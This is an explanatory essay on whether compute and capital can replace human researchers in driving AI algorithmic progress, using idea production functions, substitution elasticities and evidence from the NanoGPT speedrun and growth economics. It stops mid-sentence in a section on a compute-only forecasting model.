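# Can capital and compute replace researchers in AI algorithmic progress?

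## The question, the inputs and the elasticity of substitution

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall in the computation, or compute, needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Along with bigger computers and better data, it is one of the main reasons AI systems improve. If a developer's methods become twice as efficient, it can rebuild last year's model with half the chips, or use the same chips to build a model that would once have needed twice as many. Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, and the tests run on the same costly hardware as the finished models. Forecasts of AI therefore depend on a question from the economics of research: how much faster do ideas come if money can buy many more chips but few more researchers?

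Economists and forecasters give four broad answers: the number of researchers determines the pace of algorithmic progress, capital and compute determine it, each limits the other, or compute will eventually supply the researchers. One equation can express all four, and much of the disagreement is about its parameter values.

### How fast algorithms improve

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, isolates algorithmic progress unusually well. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of unseen text. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The chips and the target stayed the same, so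 the 31-fold speedup came from better methods.

This speedup is hard to convert into an annual rate. Thirty-one-fold in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but the early records came mostly from catching up with techniques that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ideas and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* instead treats the contest as a proxy for all progress since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, the model that the contest imitates. Over those seven years, the saving in arithmetic operations is about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.2-fold with the gains from better training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of performance fell by a factor of 700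 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher when they draw on larger models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Their first version gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the published version gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

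Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 standard tests on a single scale of capability. They measured how capability rises with compute within a family of models that share a training recipe, then credited the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate of that remaining improvement is sixfold a year, based on three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Across those families, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

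The highest commonly cited figure comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This includes gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoner. He says the guess might change from one day to the next.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend as much on what is measured as on the method used. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and general-knowledge tests, and more than tenfold on mathematics and coding. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, showed for image recognition that choosing an easy or a hard performance threshold can change one common type of estimate by a factor of about ten. The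 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that matches each level of capability with the least compute. This measures how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, so it should not be used to forecast progress at the frontier. For large models, three to ten times a year is a reasonable working range, though both ends are quite uncertain.

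Some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, which makes it harder to separate the contribution of researchers from that of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), as recounted by Epoch AI's Ho, found that a modern Transformer (the design behind current language models) was more efficient than an older design, the LSTM, by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The paper calculates that two such scale-dependent changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, part of the measured progress came from a few old ideas yielding more as training runs got larger, rather than from new ideas. The evidence is thin at the scales that matter, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the argument extrapolates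 to 10^23. Ho also thinks that better data explains much of the measured gain. The possible effects of scale and data are both reasons not to attribute a threefold annual improvement to researchers alone.

### What goes into AI research

Researchers supply cognitive labour, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting confusing results. Researcher headcount is the number of people who do this work, and it is smaller than a laboratory's total staff. Cognitive labour is broader than researcher headcount because AI systems can do some of it too.

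Compute has three uses that are easy to confuse. Experimental compute is for testing ideas, and the models trained with it need not be released. Training compute goes into a model's final training run. Inference compute runs an existing model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the lab's next experiment. The same chip can be used for all three.

In a second note on the speedrun, METR (2026) estimated the costs of human labour, experiments and running AI agents separately. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. When AI agents attempted the same job, with constant access to four H100 nodes, METR still had to pay for experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted experiments, so this share doesn't show how a laboratory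 should divide its spending.

The remaining input is infrastructure, meaning the clusters that link chips together, the tools for launching and monitoring experiments, and shared code. One speedrun record was 30% faster than the last, essentially because a contributor switched to FlexAttention, a sophisticated and newly released software library.

Every input here except the researchers is capital-like, meaning that a laboratory can buy and accumulate it. Shared code and inference compute fit the category awkwardly. Shared code is the product of earlier people's thinking, so a laboratory that acquires more tools is still drawing on other people's past labour. Inference compute is accounted for as capital, but it may do a researcher's job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines compute to include hardware, software and infrastructure. That definition is reasonable for describing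 what drives AI in general, but it hides distinctions needed to judge whether capital and compute can replace researchers.

### Three questions that often run together

"Can compute replace researchers?" may mean that a laboratory with fewer people could keep up its pace by running more experiments. With plenty of chips, a team can try two hundred settings and keep the best, instead of having to reason its way to a shortlist. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the reverse substitution, in which careful design and selection can save experiments, though sceptics reply that researchers must eventually run an expensive test of any idea. In this reading, people and experiments are separate inputs, and the question is how well one can substitute for the other.

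A different reading is that machines could do the people's own work. Whitfill and Wu model this by redefining labour. Suppose an AI system matches a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. Total cognitive labour is then

L = H + A·K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Nothing in this equation makes experiments cheaper or less necessary. A laboratory could automate every researcher and still wait on its experiments, so "yes" to the automation question is compatible with "no" to the one about experiments.

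Papers on this subject sometimes define "compute" and "substitution" differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), "compute" is the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and the elasticity of substitution describes how well one research task can make up for another when only humans can do some of the tasks. That elasticity does not measure how well experiments can substitute for people, so it is the wrong number to use for that trade-off.

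A single large purchase of chips may speed up research for a while but not sustain it in the long run. Whether capital can sustain progress once the number of researchers stops growing depends on how well it substitutes for them, whether the capital stock keeps growing, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the flow of new ideas from the existing stock of ideas and the effort that goes into finding more. In the form that Whitfill and Wu use, it is

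Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given performance, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. Ȧ is how much A rises per unit of time. K is capital-like research inputs, here mainly experimental compute, and L is cognitive labour. F combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a scaling constant.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past ideas affect the difficulty of finding new ones. When φ = 1, constant effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement. When φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort. For instance, if φ = 0 and λ = 1, effort must double each time efficiency doubles to maintain the same percentage rate of improvement.

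The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the flow of ideas. At λ = 0.5, it yields only 1.4 times as much, because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. A large population of AI researchers would have the same problem. Phil Trammell argues in a report, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining work could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

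That leaves F, where the dispute over capital and people is. The usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [β·K^ρ + (1 − β)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight β (beta) measures how much capital counts in research. Whitfill and Wu write this weight as γ, while Cunningham and colleagues use β for a different quantity, 1 − φ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If researchers' pay rises 10% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher by about 5% when σ is 0.5, and by about 20% when σ is 2. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, which means the scarcer one limits output, and substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^β ·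 L^(1−β).

### Ten times the compute, the same number of people

Suppose a laboratory has equal weights (β = 0.5) and starts with compute, headcount and research effort all equal to 1. Equal weights mean that, at this starting point, 1% more compute adds 0.5% to research effort, and a cost-minimising laboratory would spend as much on experiments as on people. If the laboratory then multiplies its compute by ten and hires nobody, at σ = 0.5 (so ρ = −1) its research effort rises to 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The other rows are calculated the same way.

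| σ | Effort with 10× compute | Effort with 100× compute | Ceiling with unlimited compute | Compute that makes up for losing half the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 2.5× |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 2× |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 1.7× |

The dividing line is σ = 1 because below it a fixed headcount limits effort, however much compute is added. Effort can still grow a lot before it nears that limit. At σ = 0.75, a tenfold rise in compute multiplies effort by 2.5, compared with 4.3 at σ = 2, and a laboratory might have trouble telling which case applied. With a hundredfold rise, the multipliers are 4.5 and 30. Evidence from modest changes in the ratio of compute to people is therefore a weak guide to the effects of very large ones. Direct measurement has not settled whether σ is above or below 1 either, since Whitfill and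 Wu's two estimates fall on opposite sides.

These multiples refer to research effort, and the flow of ideas may rise by less. With λ = 0.5, multiplying effort by 2.5 multiplies the flow of ideas by only 1.6.

Suppose compute grows fourfold every year while headcount stays fixed, with λ = 1 and φ = 0. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency doubles each year if σ = 1 and the inputs have equal weights. If σ = 2, its growth approaches fourfold a year. If σ is below 1, effort approaches its ceiling and the percentage rate of improvement falls towards zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the same qualitative difference between the cases holds whenever φ is below 1.

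Forecasters care about σ because compute and research staff have different growth prospects. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the total stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Total staff at the leading laboratories also grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, so the laboratories have not yet faced anything like the fixed headcount in the example. But at 2.5-fold growth a year, staff would increase about a hundredfold in five years, and a laboratory of 2,000 people would need nearly 200,000. Training a researcher takes years, and rival laboratories recruit from the same pool. Power and finance also limit chip supply, but it can plausibly keep growing several-fold a year for longer than the number of trained people can. A forecaster who extends past algorithmic progress beyond the point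 where staff growth slows is assuming something about σ, or about how soon machines can do the researchers' work, even if the forecast mentions neither.

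## The view that researcher numbers set the pace

One view leaves capital out of the search for ideas. It sets β, capital's weight in the idea production function, to zero, so research effort is simply the amount of cognitive labour and a bigger cluster adds nothing to it. Its proponents accept that laboratories need equipment, but argue that someone had to design it first and that the money to buy it comes from income that earlier ideas made possible. They conclude that, over the long run, equipment can grow only as fast as people and their ideas allow.

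### One idea can serve everyone

The reasoning starts from Romer (1990), whose *Endogenous Technological Change* built a model of economic growth in which ideas are nonrival. Any number of firms can use the same design at once, whereas a machine is rival, since only one firm can use it at a time. Romer's example is a manufacturer that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubles the engineering time and designs a 30-megabyte drive, it produces three times the original storage from twice the inputs.

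Algorithms fit this description well. A better training method costs the same to discover whether one laboratory uses it or a hundred do. But the skill needed to discover it is tied to individual people. Romer points out that a person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Skills are also lost when the people who have them die, so each generation has to learn them again, while ideas remain available.

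In Romer's model, new designs come from skilled people and the existing stock of designs:

Ȧ = θ · A · H

where H is the human capital in research, meaning people weighted by their education and training. This is the idea production function with φ = 1, λ = 1 and no capital. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of θH. A constant research workforce therefore produces constant percentage growth for ever, and a workforce twice as large doubles the rate. Total population doesn't enter the equation, and Romer concluded that a large population is not enough to generate growth.

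Romer acknowledged that he left capital and ordinary labour out of research largely for analytical convenience. This took the plausible idea that research relies heavily on skill and knowledge to an extreme. Because he assumed capital away, his model is not evidence that capital is unimportant in research. He also wrote that unbounded growth was more like an assumption than a result, since it depends on new designs rising in proportion to A. He chose that form partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

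### Population and technology over a million years

If ideas come from people and everyone can use them, larger populations should invent faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. In his simplest model, each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows to the limit that technology can support. More people then produce better technology, which supports more people, so the population's growth rate should rise with its size.

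World population growth sped up over most of history. On Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Growth was about 2% a year in the 1960s, before it began to slow.

Many things besides population have risen over the last ten thousand years, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and so probably by initial population. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania lacked even mainland Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If technology were unrelated to initial population,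 the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24.

The match is striking, but there are only four regions, and the larger ones may have had other advantages, such as more species worth domesticating. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World's density, it predicted a density for the Americas that was about a sixth of the estimated figure. The comparison also can't separate the effect of people from that of their tools, because regions with more people also had more farms, ships and workshops, and Kremer's regional data include only land and population.

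Kremer's argument does help to show that the relevant headcount is the whole field's. Belgium was richer than Zaire, which had more people, because Belgium could use what other countries had invented. We therefore learn little about where ideas come from by comparing places that share technology. AI laboratories also borrow from each other. Most of the early gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from techniques published elsewhere, so counting its 36 contributors would miss the people who invented those techniques.

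### Why growth needs a growing number of researchers

Romer's equation implies that growth should accelerate as the research workforce grows. Research workforces in modern economies have grown enormously, but growth hasn't accelerated. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction, called the scale effect, is inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries, and he modified the model to remove it. His version allows φ to be less than 1, so that percentage gains get harder to find.

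The result takes only a few lines. With researchers as the only input, the idea production function is

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · L^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

On a balanced growth path g is constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If headcount L grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g, because A itself grows at g. Setting the two equal gives

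g = λn / (1 − φ)

The long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Doubling headcount once raises the growth rate only temporarily, though it leaves efficiency permanently higher than it would have been. If headcount instead doubles every year and λ = 1, efficiency doubles every year when φ = 0, quadruples when φ = 0.5, and rises by 41% when φ = −1. Kremer showed that population history is also compatible with φ below 1, so the long acceleration he documented doesn't favour Romer's version over Jones's.

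When headcount stops growing, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. Researchers keep finding new ideas, but each is a smaller percentage improvement on what came before. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been rising threefold a year, with φ = 0 and λ = 1, and headcount then stops growing. After one year, efficiency is 2.1 times its starting level, rather than 3 times. After five years it is about 6.5 times, rather than 243 times, and after ten years it is growing at only about 9% a year.

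All of this depends on people being the only input that grows. If capital has any weight in research, its growth counts as well.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the decline in research productivity that Jones's model requires. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If Romer's equation were right, this ratio would stay constant.

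Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of their data as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues calculated this figure by gathering the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers, estimating how much of each budget went to chips, and dividing the total by the average income of college-educated men. Since the growth rate of chip density stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, an 18-fold rise in effort means an 18-fold fall in research productivity, or 6.8% a year. The industry-wide estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending is included.

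The working paper reports similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of a sample of publicly traded firms. In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half, which together imply a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

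The 18-fold fall was spread over more than 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, that corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. If AI algorithms had the same φ, the field that stopped expanding in the earlier example would reach about 41 times its starting efficiency after five years, compared with 6.5 times at φ = 0. Growth would eventually fall to zero in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal for a five-year forecast.

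The 18-fold figure, however, measures "effective researchers", which according to the OECD are the number of scientists a research budget could employ if all of it went on scientists. Some of the budget goes on equipment and materials, so the figure is not a count of people. A laboratory that pays 50 researchers $100,000 each and spends $5 million on equipment has 100 effective researchers. If it triples its equipment budget and hires nobody, it has 200.

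Bloom and colleagues had good reasons for measuring effort this way. Wages rise with technology, so measuring effort by spending alone would make research productivity appear to fall even if ideas had not become harder to find. Pay also adjusts for talent, since less able recruits earn less and add less to the total. But the measure doesn't separate people from capital. Effort could rise 18-fold because firms hired 18 times as many people, or because they hired far fewer than that and equipped them much better. The measure also understates the growth in researchers' equipment where that equipment became cheaper relative to wages, as computing did. The study is therefore good evidence that φ is below 1, but weak evidence that researchers, rather than their equipment, set the pace.

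### Counting patents instead of growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute even the claim that ideas have become harder to find. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Fort and colleagues count patents instead, matching US patents to census records of private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021.

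They find that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research and development (R&D) rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies, so earlier studies that relied on those companies may have missed a growing share of invention. Patenting also became more responsive to spending. A firm that spent 1% more on R&D later obtained about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, also rose relative to spending. The magazine Asterisk, covering an earlier version of the study, reported a threefold rise in breakthroughs per dollar and a 50% rise in patents overall, but cautioned that the second increase was statistically uncertain.

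The choice of deflator doesn't explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices rather than skilled wages. If wages rise faster than prices, this makes research inputs appear to grow more, which works against their finding.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as one idea, and they concede that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort and colleagues count patents, each of which may add a smaller percentage to a growing stock. If a given research effort always produces the same number of patents, the percentage growth it generates still falls over time, as in Jones's model with φ = 0. If that number rises, φ is above zero but may still be below 1. Taken at face value, the patent evidence counts against a strongly negative φ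 but not against Jones's formula. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that unpatented ideas may have become harder to find.

Their criticism is stronger for whole economies than for algorithms. An invention raises national productivity only if firms adopt it, and Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets that no longer shift business towards the most productive firms. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that growth needs an army of AI researchers if Bloom and colleagues are right, but that the new findings cast doubt on their diagnosis. (Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the group.) Algorithmic progress is more like progress in chip density, because developers can measure the compute a method saves before any customer buys anything, so the Moore's Law result is the more useful precedent for AI.

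### Judgement and pay in AI research

In AI, the case for researchers is more persuasive when it rests on their judgement than on their number. A laboratory might have a thousand plausible experiments and enough compute for fifty. Its progress depends on how well its researchers choose the fifty and whether they can tell if an odd result is a discovery or a bug. This skill is rival in Romer's sense because a good researcher can follow only so many projects. Training another takes years, so in the short run extra money mostly raises pay rather than the number of people with the skill.

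If judgement matters most, a thousand average recruits may add very little, and L in Jones's equation should weight people by skill, as Romer's human capital does. The growth rate of the total research workforce would then be a poor guide to n. The supply of excellent researchers could stagnate while laboratories hired rapidly, or AI tools could let the best researchers direct more work.

Very large pay offers suggest that laboratories consider certain people scarce and valuable, but they do not prove that researchers are the bottleneck. Pay should rise whenever compute becomes more plentiful and researchers are needed to use it, even if the two are fairly good substitutes. If compute per researcher rises tenfold and laboratories pay for each input according to what it adds at the margin, the constant-elasticity function gives the following changes.

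| σ | Researchers' pay relative to the price of compute | Spending on researchers relative to spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times higher | 10 times higher |
| 1 | 10 times higher | unchanged |
| 2 | 3.2 times higher | about a third as high |

Pay rises in every row, so high pay alone is weak evidence about σ. The researchers' share of the research budget is more informative, because it rises with compute per researcher only if σ is below 1. Even this share can mislead, because a laboratory may pay a premium to hire away a competitor's researcher or gain its know-how, and that premium adds nothing to the field's stock of ideas.

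Laboratories buy compute for experiments, which they wouldn't do if they believed that β was zero and experiments contributed nothing. The pure headcount model therefore can't accurately describe AI research from one year to the next, but it is harder to dismiss as a long-run claim. The chips that laboratories buy are the product of four decades in which the semiconductor industry kept increasing its research effort, and it isn't obvious that compute could keep growing at its present rate if that effort stopped growing.

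## The view that capital and compute set the pace

Economists who count capital as an input to research start from the fact that researchers need equipment. A project page at SGH, the Warsaw School of Economics, lists examples including office computers, the Large Hadron Collider and the AI algorithms that biologists use in genome sequencing. Better equipment seems to produce more research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite the Diamond Light Source, a British particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than scientists elsewhere in the country.

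Money can also expand the stock of equipment much faster than the supply of trained people. On this view, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how much capital a society invests in research.

### The lab equipment model

In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990) studied whether trade between similar economies could permanently raise growth. They compared two descriptions of research. In Romer's equation, the only inputs are skilled people and existing designs. In the other, which they call the lab equipment specification, research uses skilled people, ordinary labour and capital goods (their examples are personal computers and oscilloscopes) in the same proportions as manufacturing. An economy that gives up one unit of manufactured goods therefore frees enough inputs to produce a fixed number of new designs, so it can speed up progress by consuming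 less.

Researchers in this model gain nothing from knowing about earlier designs. Past ideas help in a different way, because every design adds a new type of capital good, and a given amount of capital is more productive when firms spread it over more types. If L stands for skilled and ordinary labour together, and firms spread their capital K evenly over the A types that exist, the equation becomes

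Ȧ = B · A^(1−β) · K^β · L^(1−β)

where B is a constant. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β. Doubling both A and K doubles the flow of new designs, which leaves the percentage growth rate where it was. A fixed workforce can therefore sustain constant growth for ever, as long as capital and ideas keep growing together.

In the lab equipment model, a larger workforce still raises the return on capital and with it the growth rate, so two identical countries grow faster after they merge their economies. Jones later rejected this scale effect. Rivera-Batiz and Romer took the size of the workforce as given, and they cautioned that neither of their specifications fully described research.

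Howitt and Aghion (1998), in *Capital Accumulation and Innovation as Complementary Factors in Long-Run Growth*, added capital to their earlier model of creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones. In the new model, the rate of technological change depends on capital per effective worker, which is capital divided by a workforce adjusted for its level of technology. A subsidy for capital accumulation permanently raises the growth rate, which it did not do in previous models. Howitt and Aghion say the key assumption is that research uses capital.

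### What capital adds when it grows with output

Growth with a fixed workforce depends on the exponents of A and K in the lab equipment equation adding up to exactly 1. To see what happens when they don't, let research effort be K^β · L^(1−β), which is the case where σ = 1. The idea production function is then

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · (K^β · L^(1−β))^λ

On a balanced growth path the growth rate of ideas, g, is constant. As in Jones's model, research effort must therefore grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

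(1 − φ)g = λ[β·g_K + (1 − β)n]

Here g_K is the growth rate of research capital and n is the growth rate of headcount. Suppose investors put a constant share of output into research capital, so that capital grows as fast as output. In the standard growth model, output per person grows at the same rate as ideas, and total output at g + n. Substituting g + n for g_K and collecting terms gives

g = λn / (1 − φ − λβ)

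Capital's weight appears only in the denominator. Ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more capital, and the capital helps find more ideas, so any given n produces faster growth than it would without capital. But if n is zero, g is zero too, so capital can't replace growth in the research workforce.

If λ = 1, φ = −1, β = 0.4 and headcount grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 0.625% a year (1%/1.6), compared with 0.5% if capital played no part in research.

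Growth accounting would make capital look much more important than that. In this method, an input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its weight. Capital grows by 1.625% a year and has a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.65 percentage points. Headcount grows by 1% and has a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.6 points. Capital therefore accounts for 52% of the growth in research inputs, even though all growth would eventually stop if headcount stopped growing. The accounts are accurate, but they don't explain why capital grew. For the same reason, a period in which equipment grew faster than the number of researchers can't show by itself that equipment would have kept growing without them.

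The exception is when φ + λβ reaches 1. The denominator is then zero, so the formula no longer applies, and a constant workforce can sustain constant growth. The lab equipment model is exactly at this threshold. Above it, growth accelerates without limit. The β needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on φ. At φ = −1 and λ = 1, β would have to be 2, which is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1. With the same λ and the φ of about 0.8 that the history of Moore's Law suggests, a β of only 0.2 would be enough.

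Growiec (2022), in *R&D Capital*, describes ideas and research capital as a dual engine of growth and shows that together they can sustain balanced growth under decreasing returns, even if the population doesn't grow. In the formula above, this can happen when the returns to ideas and to capital are each below 1 but sum to 1, for example with φ = 0.6 and λβ = 0.4.

Nothing seems to force the sum to equal exactly 1, and growth eventually dies out at 0.95 and explodes at 1.05. In practice, a sum close to 1 may be good enough. Suppose ideas are growing by 2% a year when headcount stops rising, and capital keeps pace with ideas. With a sum of 0.95, growth is still about 1.9% fifty years later. With the sum of −0.6 from the worked example, it has fallen to about 0.8%.

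### Cheaper compute, and the people who make it cheaper

Compute differs from most equipment because it keeps getting cheaper, so a laboratory that spends the same amount every year still gets more of it. If q is the rate at which compute gets cheaper, research capital grows at g + n + q, and the same algebra gives

g = λ(n + βq) / (1 − φ − λβ)

The growth rate of ideas can be positive even when headcount is constant (n = 0). If the price of compute halves every two years, q is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. With the earlier parameter values and constant headcount, ideas grow by 0.4 × 35 / 1.6, or 8.75% a year. If headcount also grows by 1% a year, this rises to only about 9.4%. Falling compute prices account for nearly all of this growth, so the claim that compute sets the pace looks close to correct.

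However, q depends on researchers in the chip industry, and keeping up Moore's Law has taken ever more research effort. If the number of chip researchers grows at rate n, like the rest of the research workforce, then q is a multiple of n, and long-run growth is again zero when n is zero. In that case, the researchers who sustain algorithmic progress include many who work on chips rather than AI models.

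For a forecast of a few years, this may not matter much. Suppose the chip industry's research effort stopped growing today, its φ is 0.8, and prices track chip density. Compute would still be getting about 21% cheaper each year after ten years, and q would take about 14 years to fall to half its present value. An AI laboratory could keep benefiting from the chip industry's research for a long time without hiring anyone. Over several decades, though, it is a mistake to treat falling compute prices as independent of that research effort.

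### Good and poor substitutes

All these results assume that σ equals 1. If σ is below 1 and compute keeps getting more plentiful, research effort eventually grows no faster than headcount. Long-run growth falls back to Jones's λn / (1 − φ), and cheap compute gives only a one-off gain. If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows as fast as capital, whatever capital's weight is. Long-run growth is then λ(n + q) / (1 − φ − λ), provided φ + λ is below 1.

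The table gives the long-run growth of ideas with λ = 1, φ = −1 and β = 0.4.

| σ | Headcount grows 1% a year, compute price constant | Headcount constant, compute price constant | Headcount constant, compute 35% cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625% | 0 | 8.75% |
| Above 1 | 1% | 0 | 35% |

Easy substitution alone is not enough, as the zeros in the third column show. At φ = −1, ideas get harder to find so quickly that investing a constant share of output can't keep up, even when machines are very good substitutes for people. At φ = 0, the bottom row would be completely different, because φ + λ would equal 1 and investment alone could sustain growth. All the figures are long-run limits, and if σ is only a little below 1, growth may stay close to the rate in the middle row for decades.

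The assumption that capital grows with output also needs changing for AI. Investors have raised spending on AI compute far faster than the economy has grown, and better algorithms are only one influence on output. Over the next few years, it makes more sense to set g_K to the actual growth rate of compute, without assuming what drives it. But spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Once its share of output stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as output growth and falling compute prices allow.

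### Algorithmic progress as trial and error

In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms contributed as much as doubling compute budgets every nine months. Researchers may have needed growing compute to make these gains, so the gains might not continue if compute stopped growing.

Some critics object that such estimates only compare models from different years, so they measure how much less compute a newer method needs but not how much compute researchers used to find it. Researchers try many changes, most of which fail, and keep the few that work. On this account, much of what we call algorithmic progress comes from the compute used in earlier experiments. An idea may also have limited value until hardware improves. Researchers used shortcut connections between neural network layers in the late 1980s, long before they could train the very deep networks in which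 such connections proved so valuable.

The usual reply is that most experiments are small. Researchers test a change on small models, check how the benefit varies with size, and extrapolate. A ban on the largest training runs might therefore slow algorithmic progress only modestly, since thousands of small experiments could continue. This weakens the case that progress depends on giant training runs, but small experiments still need compute. They are also a less reliable guide to large models if, as MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, the most important advances save more compute at larger scales.

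The trial-and-error argument makes a good case that compute is necessary, but a less convincing one that people don't matter, because somebody has to decide what to try. A laboratory would learn very little without experiments, but it doesn't follow that one already running plenty would gain much from doubling them.

### A forecast with compute as the only research input

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build the capital view into a forecasting model by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress (β = 1). They chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, but they describe it as contestable.

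The model predicts METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, meaning the compute in the final training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since efficiency grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of experimental compute, and since Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental and training compute grow at the same rate g_C, the horizon grows at

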